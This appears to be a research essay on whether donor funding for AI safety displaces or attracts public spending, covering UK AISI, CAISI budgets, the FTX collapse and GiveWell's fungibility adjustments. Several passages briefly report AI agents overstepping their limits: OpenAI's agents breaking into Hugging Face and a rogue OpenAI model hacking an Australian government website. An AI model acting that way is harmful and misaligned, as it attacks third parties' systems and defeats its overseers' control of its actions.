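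A coalition tried again for fiscal 2026, with a letter published by Public Knowledge (2025). This time NIST's total budget rose. MacKenzie, in ARI's announcement *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, mentions the letter but does not claim that it caused the increase. The same bill gave more money to a shared computing resource for AI researchers and to the bureau that enforces export controls on chips, both of which ARI had campaigned for. ARI may have influenced Congress, or it may have asked for things Congress already wanted.

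CAISI, the part of NIST closest to the donors' interests, received no increase. The parts of the federal science budget that did well had many supporters besides the donors. Seven computing societies representing more than 310,000 people thanked appropriators for protecting NIST, the NSF and other research agencies, in a letter published by CASC (2026), an association of academic computing centres.

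Congress used something like a soft earmark for CAISI. The text that set CAISI's $10 million limit for fiscal 2026 also directs NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. Disease groups seek similar language, though theirs usually names no sum. An advocate who could not win a larger budget for CAISI might therefore still influence how it uses its existing one.

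ARI and 25 other organisations signed the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, which asks Congress to increase the budgets of NIST and CAISI. Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI did not sign it. The letter bases its case on competitiveness and President Trump's AI Action Plan, and does not use the phrase "AI safety".

The outcome for fiscal 2027 is not yet settled. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion in total. CAISI's current $10 million is roughly one dollar in every 8,000, and few legislators will spend much effort on so small an item. A modest campaign could therefore succeed where one for a billion-dollar programme would fail, but a single determined opponent could also do a lot of damage.

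### The House Science Committee's letter

NIST's plans to fund outside AI safety research quickly drew criticism. On 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, NIST staff told the committee's staff that the agency intended to make research grants to two outside groups. A committee spokeswoman said there had been no apparent competition or public notice, and that NIST did not mention the plans at a public meeting later that month or at a December briefing for congressional staff.

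The committee's leaders complained to NIST three days after that briefing. Their letter named neither group, but *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identifies one as RAND, citing two unnamed people who knew of the plans. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Its senior staff had contributed extensively to the executive order that directed NIST to set up the institute.

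Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) describes the letter as a request for details about how the institute would fund and oversee research. The committee's leaders also criticised the research itself, calling findings in the field "often self-referential" in a passage quoted by the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee. They warned that good tests of AI systems could take years to develop. A footnote cited a RAND biosecurity report as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

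These objections would apply to any research group, whoever paid for it. But the two unnamed sources said that RAND's link with Open Philanthropy worried members and their staff, which the committee has not confirmed. If the sources are right, the donor's money made a public grant harder to win, contrary to the theory that a foundation's support signals quality.

Five days after the letter, NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on testing standards. According to AIPressRoom, it is unclear whether the letter prompted this. It is also unclear whether NIST made the two grants. If it gave the money intended for RAND to another group working on the same subject, the field lost no funding.

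The institute's budget does not seem to have suffered. It received its first $10 million in the same fiscal year, and the committee's members have since become more supportive. In June 2026 they unanimously approved the bill to establish CAISI in law. Zoe Lofgren, who had led the 2023 letter with the committee's Republican chairman, said she would have supported raising CAISI's funding to $100 million, according to FedScoop.

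### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that donors had manufactured public distrust of AI. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion network financed by billionaires from the effective altruism movement (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He pointed to a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent of Americans.

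Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of the technology industry. She had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with extreme risks from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors, of which Open Philanthropy was by far the largest. She concluded that the movement was "a top down one" rather than grassroots.

Her evidence about the money is stronger than Sacks's claim about its effect. Many of the organisations do share funders, and a legislator who treats each signature on a joint letter as an independent opinion may overestimate the letter's support. But the poll doesn't show why Americans distrust AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about the extreme risks that concern the donors. If donors had shaped public opinion as thoroughly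 as Sacks believes, the public's fears would probably be more like the donors' own.

The sums in this debate have grown quickly. Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 put the total at $2.879 billion, but that figure combined money already given with projected gifts, which can't explain a budget decision or an opinion poll from 2025.

A report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claimed that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion, according to the New York Post, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The report classed only $611 million, about a tenth of the amount spent, as going to political candidates, groups that hide their donors, and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy called the Post's account deceptive.

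The larger totals almost certainly include a lot of money unrelated to AI. Tuna and Moskovitz had given just over $4 billion to all causes by late 2025, and the largest share went to global health, according to Forbes India. Three health charities, whose work includes distributing malaria prevention, deworming treatments and vitamin A, had together received $617 million, slightly more than the $611 million.

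Open Philanthropy replied to Sacks that AI has enormous potential but also poses risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum", and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage them. Tuna makes a similar case, arguing that better regulation of nuclear power could have prevented the early accidents that led America to regulate the industry almost out of existence. Berger told Smith that "you don't necessarily want" companies to regulate themselves. The Next Web reports that he also acknowledged that the name "effective altruism" has "a lot of baggage", but defended the movement's goal.

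These replies answer the charge that donors oppose technology, but not all of Weiss-Blatt's objection that a few people finance much of the debate. Donors could partly address that objection by publishing every advocacy grant, and the groups they support could disclose their main funders when they ask Congress for money. Officials could then tell when ten signatory organisations had the same donor.

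### Whether the reaction affected public budgets

The White House proposed deep cuts to American science for fiscal 2026, including 57 per cent of the NSF's budget and nearly half of NASA's science programme. But the proposal came months before Sacks's attack, and a dislike of AI safety donors cannot explain cuts to space missions. Congress rejected most of the cuts in January 2026, two months after Sacks's post, and gave NIST more money. The legislation also barred agencies from cutting a programme's funding or staff by more than 5 per cent without congressional approval. If that rule covers CAISI, hostile officials would find it hard to shrink the centre quietly.

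The administration that Sacks advised also stayed involved in the subject. In 2026 the NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge, and Kratsios told Congress that CAISI could use more resources. Officials have changed how they describe the work more than how much they spend on it. The administration removed "safety" from the US institute's name in 2025, and the institute's supporters began citing competition with China when they asked for money.

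The reaction could still affect what public money buys. In June 2026, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its tests of leading AI models. If the reports are correct, the public gets less from the same $10 million. There is no evidence that hostility to donors prompted the reported instruction.

It is harder to tell whether the reaction prevented an increase. CAISI's budget has not grown since fiscal 2024, although AI systems have become far more capable, and a legislator who saw the centre as a donors' project would not have needed to say so publicly. Without the attacks on the field by Sacks and others, Congress might have given the centre $30 million, but it might equally have given it nothing if donors had never built the field up.

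CAISI's small budget limits how much money it could lose in a backlash. Suppose a campaign might raise the centre's funding from $10 million to the $100 million a year that Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks it needs, but might also provoke opponents into closing it. Because success would add $90 million a year and failure would lose $10 million, the campaign would reduce expected public spending only if it were more than nine times as likely to close the centre as to win the increase. A backlash could do more harm than the lost funding alone if the government also lost the centre's staff and its access to companies' unreleased models.

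## What moved public AI safety budgets between 2022 and 2026

Before 2023, no government had an AI safety institute, although donors had paid for research in the field for most of a decade. Britain, the United States and Canada then each opened one within two years.

| Date | Public decision | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Britain sets up the Foundation Model Taskforce, which becomes its AI Safety Institute that November | £100 million initially |
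| March 2024 | Congress funds the US AI Safety Institute for the first time | $10 million |
| April 2024 | Canada promises an institute, which opens that November | C$50 million over five years |
| June 2025 | Britain's Spending Review funds UK AISI to 2029-30 | £240 million over four years |
| January 2026 | Congress funds CAISI for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| First half of 2026 | The White House asks Congress to fund CAISI for fiscal 2027 | $28 million, not yet approved |
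| October 2026 | Britain's Budget adds to UK AISI's funding | £120 million |

Donor spending grew much faster. No consistent data series goes back to 2022, so the record is least complete for the years when governments founded their institutes. The 2026 figures are plans or estimates, and some money is counted twice because donors fund one another.

| Donor | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
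| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Less than half the 2025 figure | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | n/a | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | n/a | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | n/a | $35 million | $20 million to $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | n/a | $10 million | $20 million |
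| Total | n/a | About $490 million | About $1.75 billion |

### The first institutes

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Britain announced its £100 million taskforce five months later. Ministers modelled it on the taskforce that had bought COVID-19 vaccines, and they wanted it to build up British AI capability as well as make AI safe. If donors' concerns had been the main reason for the funding, ministers would probably have described the taskforce differently.

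Over the following months, the taskforce focused on the dangers of the most advanced models and recruited some of the few people who had studied them. Donors had paid for much of that research, so they may have had more influence on what the £100 million bought than on whether Britain spent it. If so, r was close to zero for AI as a whole but positive for AI safety.

Britain turned the taskforce into an institute at the AI safety summit it hosted in November 2023. A summit gives its host a deadline and a reason to announce something, and the US government also announced its own institute there. Britain promised to maintain its institute's funding for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed that much public money. An official could later have used donors' spending to argue that it needed less.

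The American institute has the best-documented link to donors, because staff at RAND, which receives donor funding, helped with the executive order that led to it. But Congress gave the institute only $10 million, so donors can help design a public body without much affecting its budget.

Canada's C$50 million for its safety institute was about 2 per cent of a C$2.4 billion AI package, most of which paid for computing power. Industrial policy explains the package better than donors do. The British summit, Canadian researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, or donors who had supported the field may have helped bring about the institute.

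### Level funding in 2025

DSIT (2025) gives UK AISI £66 million for 2025-26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a cut even before inflation. It states in a footnote that the money is for maintaining current operations.

Cuts to general science funding cannot explain this, because over the same period DSIT planned to raise UKRI's annual budget from £8.8 billion to nearly £10 billion and ARIA's from £184 million to £400 million. Coefficient's commitments doubled in 2025. Of the decisions in the table, this one looks most like crowding out.

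But officials had already promised to continue the institute's funding, and the level budget could be how they kept that promise. DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* puts total public research funding in the Spending Review at £86 billion. The institute's £240 million is about a quarter of one per cent of that, so ministers are unlikely to have adjusted it to match what foundations were doing.

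Philanthropy could still crowd out government spending later under the settlement. DSIT has given itself more freedom to move money away from programmes that underspend, including those that attract few applicants. If donors funded British researchers so generously that few of them applied to UK AISI, officials could cut its grants without deciding that AI safety had enough money. There is no sign of this yet, since the Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applicants.

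### American science cuts and the request for CAISI

For fiscal 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by about $628 million, to $831.9 million, according to NIST (2025). Congress instead approved $1.85 billion. Brad Carson, president of ARI, welcomed the legislation as evidence that both parties were "prioritizing American leadership on AI".

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that $663 million of the total was for outside projects and buildings that members of Congress had chosen. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. The outside projects more than account for the $392 million increase that Federal Budget IQ reported in NIST's main research budget, so that increase is weak evidence of support for AI research.

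For fiscal 2027, the White House asked for another large cut to NIST but more money for CAISI. Gates and Szakal report that CAISI would receive $28.0 million, up from $11.0 million (slightly more than the limit Congress set for 2026). Laboratory programmes as a whole would lose 14 per cent, and a $175 million programme that helps smaller manufacturers would end. General science cuts cannot explain the requested increase of more than 150 per cent in CAISI's funding.

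The summer's security incidents can't explain these figures either, because Gates and Szakal presented them on 16 June 2026 and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The House Science Committee had also approved the bill to establish CAISI in law before the break-in, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported on 26 June.

Gates and Szakal take their reasons from the President's AI Action Plan of July 2025. They want CAISI to promote American AI abroad, study Chinese models, and test commercial systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats. Trust in AI safety donors is unlikely to be why the administration asked for the money, since its AI adviser had attacked them. It may still have relied on tests and ideas that those donors had funded. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* lists interpretability among the work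 that Congress should support. Donors have funded interpretability research for years, but so have AI companies, so the letter's wording does not show where Congress got the idea.

General enthusiasm for AI could also explain the request. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the government made the pledge even though overall federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. That $5 billion could include very little for safety. To isolate support for AI safety, one would have to check whether its share of federal AI spending was rising, not just its total.

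Congress has not yet agreed to the increase for CAISI. The House bill gives NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, even less than the White House requested. If CAISI received its full $28 million from that sum, the laboratories' other work would shrink by about 16 per cent. If donors had caused CAISI's gain, it would count as crowding in for AI safety but not for NIST's research as a whole.

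The House and Senate also disagree about science funding more broadly. COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) reports that the House bill cuts the NSF by 20 per cent, to $7.0 billion, while the White House wanted a cut of nearly 55 per cent. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* keeps the NSF at $8.8 billion and gives NIST $1.1 billion. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026).

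### After the agent incidents

HM Treasury announced the extra £120 million for UK AISI on 24 October 2026. Two days earlier, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That scare probably came too late to affect the sum, because the Treasury settles most of a Budget well before announcing it. The earlier incidents had more time to affect it, including a rogue OpenAI model's hack of an Australian government website, which became public in September.

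The new money equals half of UK AISI's four-year settlement, so ministers evidently no longer thought maintaining current operations was enough. Incidents are the most likely reason for the change. The £40 million that Professional Security lists for a National Agentic Security Unit supports this explanation. But Britain also had a new government, and techUK had lobbied for more AISI funding on behalf of industry.

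The same incidents have brought CAISI no extra money so far. In September, the White House reached a voluntary accord with AI companies that relies on them to police themselves. The government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* still puts CAISSI's annual budget at $10 million.

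Timing explains part of the difference between the two countries. Britain had a Budget due three months after the Hugging Face attack, while Congress was funding agencies through a stopgap. If Congress gives the centre more in 2027, the November 2026 elections will be another possible cause. Democrats won both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. More than two dozen House members have since joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety and innovation.

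### Evidence that donors mattered

Internal budget papers would be the most direct evidence. If DSIT had asked the Treasury for £400 million in 2025 and received £240 million because officials pointed to foundations, that would be crowding out. If its request had relied on research or staff that donors had paid for, that would suggest crowding in. No such papers appear to be public. British government records normally reach the National Archives after 20 years, so the advice that ministers received may not be available until the 2040s.

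Donors would also have a stronger claim if governments had acted before the public became worried about AI. Years of philanthropy before ChatGPT did not produce a single national institute. Donors' work may have been necessary for what followed, but it was not enough by itself.

The NSF's joint programme with Open Philanthropy is a partial exception. The NSF announced it in February 2023 after a year of negotiation, so the talks must have started before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT's release could have affected the final decision, but not the decision to start negotiating. The programme's planned $15 million of federal money is therefore the best evidence that donors attracted public spending on AI safety, although the NSF might have funded similar research anyway.

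The location of the first institutes is weaker evidence. Donor-funded groups were concentrated in Britain and the United States, which set up the first institutes, but so were the leading AI companies. A government that hosts such companies has reasons unrelated to donors to want people who can test their models.

### Why the trends do not reveal r

The main donors' spending rises by about $1.26 billion between 2025 and 2026. Before the October Budget, Britain planned to spend £6 million (about $8 million) less on UK AISI in 2026-27 than in the previous year, and CAISI's funding was level. Dividing the change in public funding by the change in private spending gives a ratio of −0.006. If the Budget's whole £120 million counts towards the same year, the ratio is about +0.12. The sign therefore depends on a single Budget, which came a few months after a series of alarming incidents.

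Neither figure is an estimate of r, because growing concern about AI raises both kinds of spending. Suppose this concern would raise public spending by b if donors gave no more than before. The change in public spending is then

ΔG = b + r × ΔD

where ΔD is the change in donors' spending. If donors spend 100 more and the government spends 40 more, all of these explanations fit.

| Increase that concern alone would cause (b) | r | Increase in public spending |
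|---|---|---|
| 90 | −0.5 | 40 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 0 | +0.4 | 40 |

In the first row, donations displace public spending equal to half their value, yet public spending still rises. The two totals alone are not enough to tell which row is correct.

A researcher could measure public concern about AI, using opinion polls or news coverage, and adjust for it. But donors also pay for campaigns and research meant to raise that concern. If a donor-funded report persuaded voters and the voters persuaded ministers, adjusting for public opinion would remove the effect the researcher wanted to measure. Without the adjustment, the estimate would still include ChatGPT's effect.

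More years of data would help only slowly. Three countries over four years provide 12 observations, and ChatGPT reached all three at once. Budgets also respond late. According to the timetable Gates and Szakal presented, work on the fiscal 2028 budget had already begun by mid-2026, more than a year before that fiscal year starts. A gift in 2026 might therefore affect American spending only in 2028 or later, after other events have intervened.

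### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

If private money suddenly disappeared for reasons unrelated to AI, researchers could separate the effect of donors on public budgets from the effect of public concern. This nearly happened in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropy financed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It opened in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. By September, it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic preparedness and other causes.

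FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, after it could not return customers' deposits. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before. Some grantees never received money they had been counting on, and others risked having to return money to the bankrupt company. The field lost at least the unpaid part of the $160 million, and perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year in later grants. Only part of this would have gone to AI safety.

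If r were close to −1, governments should have replaced most of the loss. Britain did announce its £100 million, then worth about $125 million, within six months. Suppose AI safety had lost $50 million a year. If the whole British sum were a response to that loss, r would be −2.5. One government would have replaced the lost money two and a half times over, which is far beyond complete crowding out and hard to believe.

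The obvious explanation for the change in public AI safety budgets is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Comparing public spending before and after FTX's collapse therefore can't separate the effect of losing FTX's Future Fund from the effect of ChatGPT. No government appears to have cited the loss of the Future Fund as a reason to spend more.

Even without ChatGPT, the experiment would have had flaws. FTX's collapse damaged the reputation of effective altruism, with which Bankman-Fried was closely associated, so officials may have trusted the remaining donors less. Open Philanthropy, one of those donors, also paused most new commitments in related areas while it reconsidered its standards, and its main donors' wealth had shrunk because Meta's shares had fallen sharply that year. The total loss of private money therefore differed from the Future Fund's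 budget.

Pandemic preparedness might offer a cleaner test, since the Future Fund also supported it and ChatGPT had little to do with it. But governments were cutting emergency COVID-19 spending at around the same time, which would also complicate the comparison. Comparing individual grantees looks more promising. Researchers could check whether groups that lost promised FTX money later won more public grants than similar groups that had already received theirs. They would need the Future Fund's payment records, which may survive in the bankruptcy files, and several years of public grant data. The result would apply only to individual organisations, not to government spending on the field.

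### Comparing groups just above and below a funding line

A donor that scores applications could compare how much public money later goes to applicants who scored just above and just below its funding cutoff, much as Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt did for Dutch researchers.

For this, researchers would need the scores of every applicant, including those the donor rejected, and the cutoff score for funding. They would also need records of the public grants each applicant sought and won over at least the next three years. Public databases list many successful grants, but agencies usually keep unsuccessful applications confidential. Without those applications, researchers could not tell whether a donor's grantees had failed to win public money or had stopped applying for it.

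There may be too few applicants near the funding cutoff for this comparison. Suppose 40 per cent of groups that narrowly win a philanthropic grant later win a public grant, compared with 30 per cent of groups that narrowly miss out. A simple comparison would need about 350 groups on each side of the cutoff to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. If the gap were 20 percentage points, about 90 on each side would be enough. Coefficient listed 226 AI safety grants for 2025, and it finds most of its grantees through its own research rather than open applications. Several funders would probably have to pool their records over several years. They could strengthen the study by choosing at random among borderline applicants.

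A gap between winners and losers would still not measure r for the field. Suppose a group with a new foundation grant decides not to apply for £200,000 from UK AISI's Challenge Fund, and the institute gives the money to a group that the foundation rejected. The first group now has £200,000 less public money and the second has £200,000 more, so the comparison shows a gap of £400,000 even though public spending has not changed.

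### Following donors into new countries

Researchers could estimate the effect on whole budgets if donors began funding AI safety in different countries at different times. Suppose public spending rises from 10 to 30 in a country donors have entered, and from 10 to 25 in a similar country they have not yet entered. The estimated effect is the extra 5. If donors spent 10, r is +0.5.

To measure how donors' arrival affected public spending on AI safety, researchers would need spending figures for each country that use the same definition and start several years before donors arrived. They would also need donors' grants by country and year, and their reasons for choosing each country. If a foundation went to Canada because ministers there had just promised an institute, it would look as though the foundation's grant had led to the promise. Entry dates would be more useful if they depended on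 something unrelated to government plans, such as how long it took to register a charity.

There may be too few countries to tell whether philanthropic funding affects public spending. The international network of AI safety institutes began in 2024 with only ten members. If donors had funded research in just one of ten otherwise similar countries, that country would have a one in ten chance of showing the largest growth in public spending even if the funding had no effect. Researchers normally require that chance to be one in twenty or lower.

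### Using AI companies' share sales

The planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create many new donors at once. New giving is projected at $37 billion a year and could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave away a larger share of their assets, according to TNW. The effect of a change this large would be much easier to detect than the effect of one foundation's grant.

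However, a company is most likely to go public when investors are excited about AI, and governments may be raising their AI budgets for the same reason. The date of the listing is therefore a poor instrument unless something unrelated to AI, such as a general market crash, delays it. The date when employees can first sell their shares is better, because companies normally set it in advance.

Researchers could also compare subjects within AI safety, much as Blume-Kohout and colleagues used universities' earlier specialities to predict their federal funding. Suppose that before the listing, the new donors planned to give 60 per cent of their money to alignment research and 5 per cent to model testing. If they then give $1 billion, their predicted giving is $600 million for alignment and $50 million for testing, a difference of $550 million. If public spending on alignment grows by $11 million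 more than public spending on testing, the estimate of r is 11 divided by 550, or +0.02.

This works only if nothing else shifts the balance between alignment and testing at the same time. A security incident could easily do so by making ministers want more testing. Researchers would need donors' plans from before the listing, the dates and sizes of their share sales, and their later grants by subject. Some of this would be hard to get because Americans can give through donor-advised funds, which do not have to reveal which donor recommended a grant. Governments would also have to publish separate figures for alignment, testing and other work, but Congress has so far set a single limit for CAISI as a whole.

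## How the government's response changes the value of a donation

Even an exact estimate of r would not tell a donor whether a grant was worth making. It would show how much public money the grant moved into or out of AI safety, but not how much good that money did there or would have done elsewhere. A simple formula takes all of this into account:

value of a donated dollar = v + r(g − w)

Suppose the donor's own dollar is worth v = 1 in the field, a public dollar is worth g = 0.6 there, and that public dollar is worth w = 0.2 in its next-best use. At r = −0.8, officials move 80 cents out of the field, which loses 0.48 of value there and gains 0.16 elsewhere, so the donated dollar is worth 0.68 overall. At r = +0.5, officials move 50 cents into the field, which gains 0.30 there and loses 0.10 elsewhere, so the donated dollar is worth 1.20.

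Leaving out w would lower the value at r = −0.8 to 0.52, because the displaced public money would be counted as achieving nothing elsewhere. It would raise the value at r = +0.5 to 1.30, because the loss to other programmes that could have used the money would be ignored. A donor who cares only about AI safety may be content to leave w out, but should still ask where displaced money goes. If officials spend it on speeding up the development of dangerous AI, the donor may consider w negative. With w at −0.2, the gift at r = −0.8 is worth 0.36.

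How much r matters depends on the gap between g and w. With the gap of 0.4 in the example, r would have to fall below −2.5 before the gift did more harm than good. With no gap, r makes no difference. GiveWell faced a situation close to having no gap after the US cut its foreign aid in 2025, when GiveWell paid for preventive malaria medicine for children in several African countries. GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps in Guinea, Mali, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Togo* (2025) acknowledges that the countries' own governments might otherwise have paid. GiveWell guessed that the governments would spend on other needs first, such as treating malaria, and had no strong view on which use was better.

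### When public money buys more or less

In the example, a public dollar achieves less than a donor's. That may be true of research grants, which governments often award slowly, but it is less plausible for work that needs classified information or legal powers. The table shows how the result changes with g when v is 1 and w is 0.2.

| What the public dollar pays for | g | Value of a donated dollar at r = −0.8 | Value at r = +0.5 |
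|---|---|---|---|
| Research, as in the first example | 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| The same research three years later | 0.31 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Research under tight restrictions | 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.95 |
| Testing that only a government can do | 2.0 | −0.44 | 1.90 |

In the second row, research loses a fifth of its value each year, as it might if AI develops quickly. Displacing or attracting a slow public programme then makes little difference to the value of a donation. In the third row, the public dollar would do more good outside the field, so displacing it makes the donation more valuable. A ban on publishing test results, like the one reportedly imposed on CAISI, could lower g in this way.

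In the last row, a gift that displaces public money does more harm than good. A high g and a very negative r are unlikely to occur together, because officials have most reason to cut work that donors also fund, and a government has no special advantage in most of that work. But a finance ministry could cut a whole institute because donors fund "AI safety", without noticing that no donor can replace the institute's testing team.

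Legislation gives an agency its legal powers, while money affects how well the agency can use them. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office was due to gain binding powers over the most advanced models on 2 August 2026 but lacked the capacity to enforce some of its standards. Founders Pledge, which runs a fund for global catastrophic risks, directed $700,000 to two nonprofits, FAR.AI and Apart Research, to develop tests of whether AI models manipulate people.

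Such a grant can be valuable even if r is zero, because it helps the office achieve more with its existing budget. The formula has to include that benefit in v. It should also subtract any damage to public programmes, such as UK AISI's loss of alignment researchers to Resolution.

A public body might also outlast the donors who supported the field, which would raise g. But Founders Pledge warned that political support for UK AISI had weakened and that a government could quickly dismantle what had taken years to build. It directed $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and communications to defend the country's AI safety institutions. The October Budget then gave UK AISI more money. Donors should still reduce g by the chance that a public programme closes before it produces the results they hope for.

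### GiveWell's adjustments for other funders

For years, GiveWell has estimated how its grants affect other funders' spending. It calls attracting their money "leverage" and displacing it "funging", from "fungibility".

In an example from GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018), a charity spends $5,000 on pills, which leads the government to spend $5,000 distributing them. The programme saves 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have spent its money on something that saved 250 lives.

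| Method | Calculation | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's costs equally (2011) | $10,000 / 1,000 | $10.00 |
| Count government costs at half, because their alternative use was half as effective (2014 to 2016) | $7,500 / 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count only the charity's costs, and subtract the lives the government would have saved anyway (since 2017) | $5,000 / 750 | $6.67 |

The last method matches the formula. Here r is +1, so each charity dollar attracts one public dollar, and together they save 0.2 lives. The public dollar would have saved 0.05 lives elsewhere, so the charity's dollar saves an extra 0.15 lives.

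The change of method mattered most for charities that depended on other funders. In GiveWell's 2017 estimates, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity, looked twice as cost-effective as it would have if all costs counted equally. Governments and drug companies covered about 60 per cent of its programmes' costs, and GiveWell expected that they would otherwise have used most of those resources less valuably. The Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bednets, looked 20 per cent less cost-effective, partly because other funders had paid for some of the distributions it considered but did not fund.

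GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) applies the same reasoning to preventive malaria medicine in two places. In Sokoto State, Nigeria, GiveWell thought there was a 20 per cent chance that, without its funding, the medicine would be paid for by the US President's Malaria Initiative or the Global Fund, an international body that finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In Togo, it put the chance at 65 per cent. It estimated that Global Fund money was about 14 per cent as valuable in its other uses as when spent on the medicine.

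The donor and the other funder would pay for the same medicine, so v and g are both 1. The value of w is 0.14. In Sokoto, a donation has a 20 per cent chance of displacing another funder's whole contribution, so r averages −0.2 and a donated dollar keeps about 83 per cent of its value. In Togo, r is −0.65 and the dollar keeps about 44 per cent. This calculation simplifies GiveWell's model, in which displacement lowers the programme's value by 7 to 51 per cent depending on the place.

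GiveWell rated the programme in Sokoto about 30 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, and the programme in Togo about 11 times. On the simplified figures, displacement alone would lower Sokoto's rating only to about 16, so other differences between the two places must also matter.

When a reader asked why GiveWell had chosen 20 per cent rather than 1, 5 or 80, its staff replied that such figures are "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) estimates that displacement lowers the programme's value by 43 per cent in Burkina Faso, with a likely range of 23 to 64 per cent.

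GiveWell has some direct evidence of displacement. National malaria programmes have asked the Global Fund for less money, subtracting the amount they expected from Malaria Consortium, the charity that receives GiveWell's grants. Officials who plan AI safety budgets probably have no such figure to subtract, since most donor money goes to independent organisations.

GiveWell acknowledged in 2018 that its model left out the possibility that a government would eventually take over a programme after donors had shown that it worked. It considered this possibility separately, without quantifying it. The omission would matter more in AI safety, where donors who hope to attract public money often have to rely on this long-term effect.

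A donor can also design a grant to displace less government spending. When US aid cuts threatened malaria campaigns in 2025, GiveWell guaranteed to fund some of them if the US funding did not return. GiveWell (2025) reports that it helped pay for preparations in six countries but for the campaign itself in only one, because the others got their US funding back in time.

An AI safety donor could similarly promise to keep a public research team working if a legislature failed to renew the team's budget. Officials looking for savings might then cut the budget because of the promise.

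### Counting the same public dollar several times

Claims about leverage can easily exaggerate what donors achieve. GiveWell's *Leverage in charity* (2011) describes a hypothetical charity that asks 50 million people to give $1 each, on condition that all the others give too. Each donor could claim to have attracted nearly $50 million, although the charity would receive only $50 million in total.

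GiveWell also warned that a high ratio can mean that the other funder is attracting the donor's money. A funder that pays 90 per cent of a project's cost might well have paid the last 10 per cent too. By this reasoning, the plan to spend three federal dollars for each donated dollar in the NSF's safety programme is a reason to doubt that r was +3.

Donors' claims can add up to more public money than the government gave, even when each claim is correct on its own. Suppose three foundations give $1 million each to a programme, and the government adds $6 million only if all three take part. Each foundation can correctly calculate an r of +6 for its own gift, because the government would add nothing if that foundation withdrew. Adding up their claims gives $18 million of public money, three times the real amount. For the three gifts together, r is +2.

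*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that each participant is right to claim the whole effect if nothing would have happened without that participant. Adding these claims together is a mistake, because each one measures the effect of one donor leaving, not the effect of all of them leaving.

But donors who each calculate correctly can still make a poor choice as a group, as one commenter on the post pointed out. With the values from the first example, each foundation calculates that its dollar is worth 1 + 6 × 0.4, or 3.4. If another project is worth 2.5 per dollar and needs no public money, no foundation has a reason to switch to it alone. But the joint programme is worth only 1.8 per donated dollar overall, so all three would do better by switching together.

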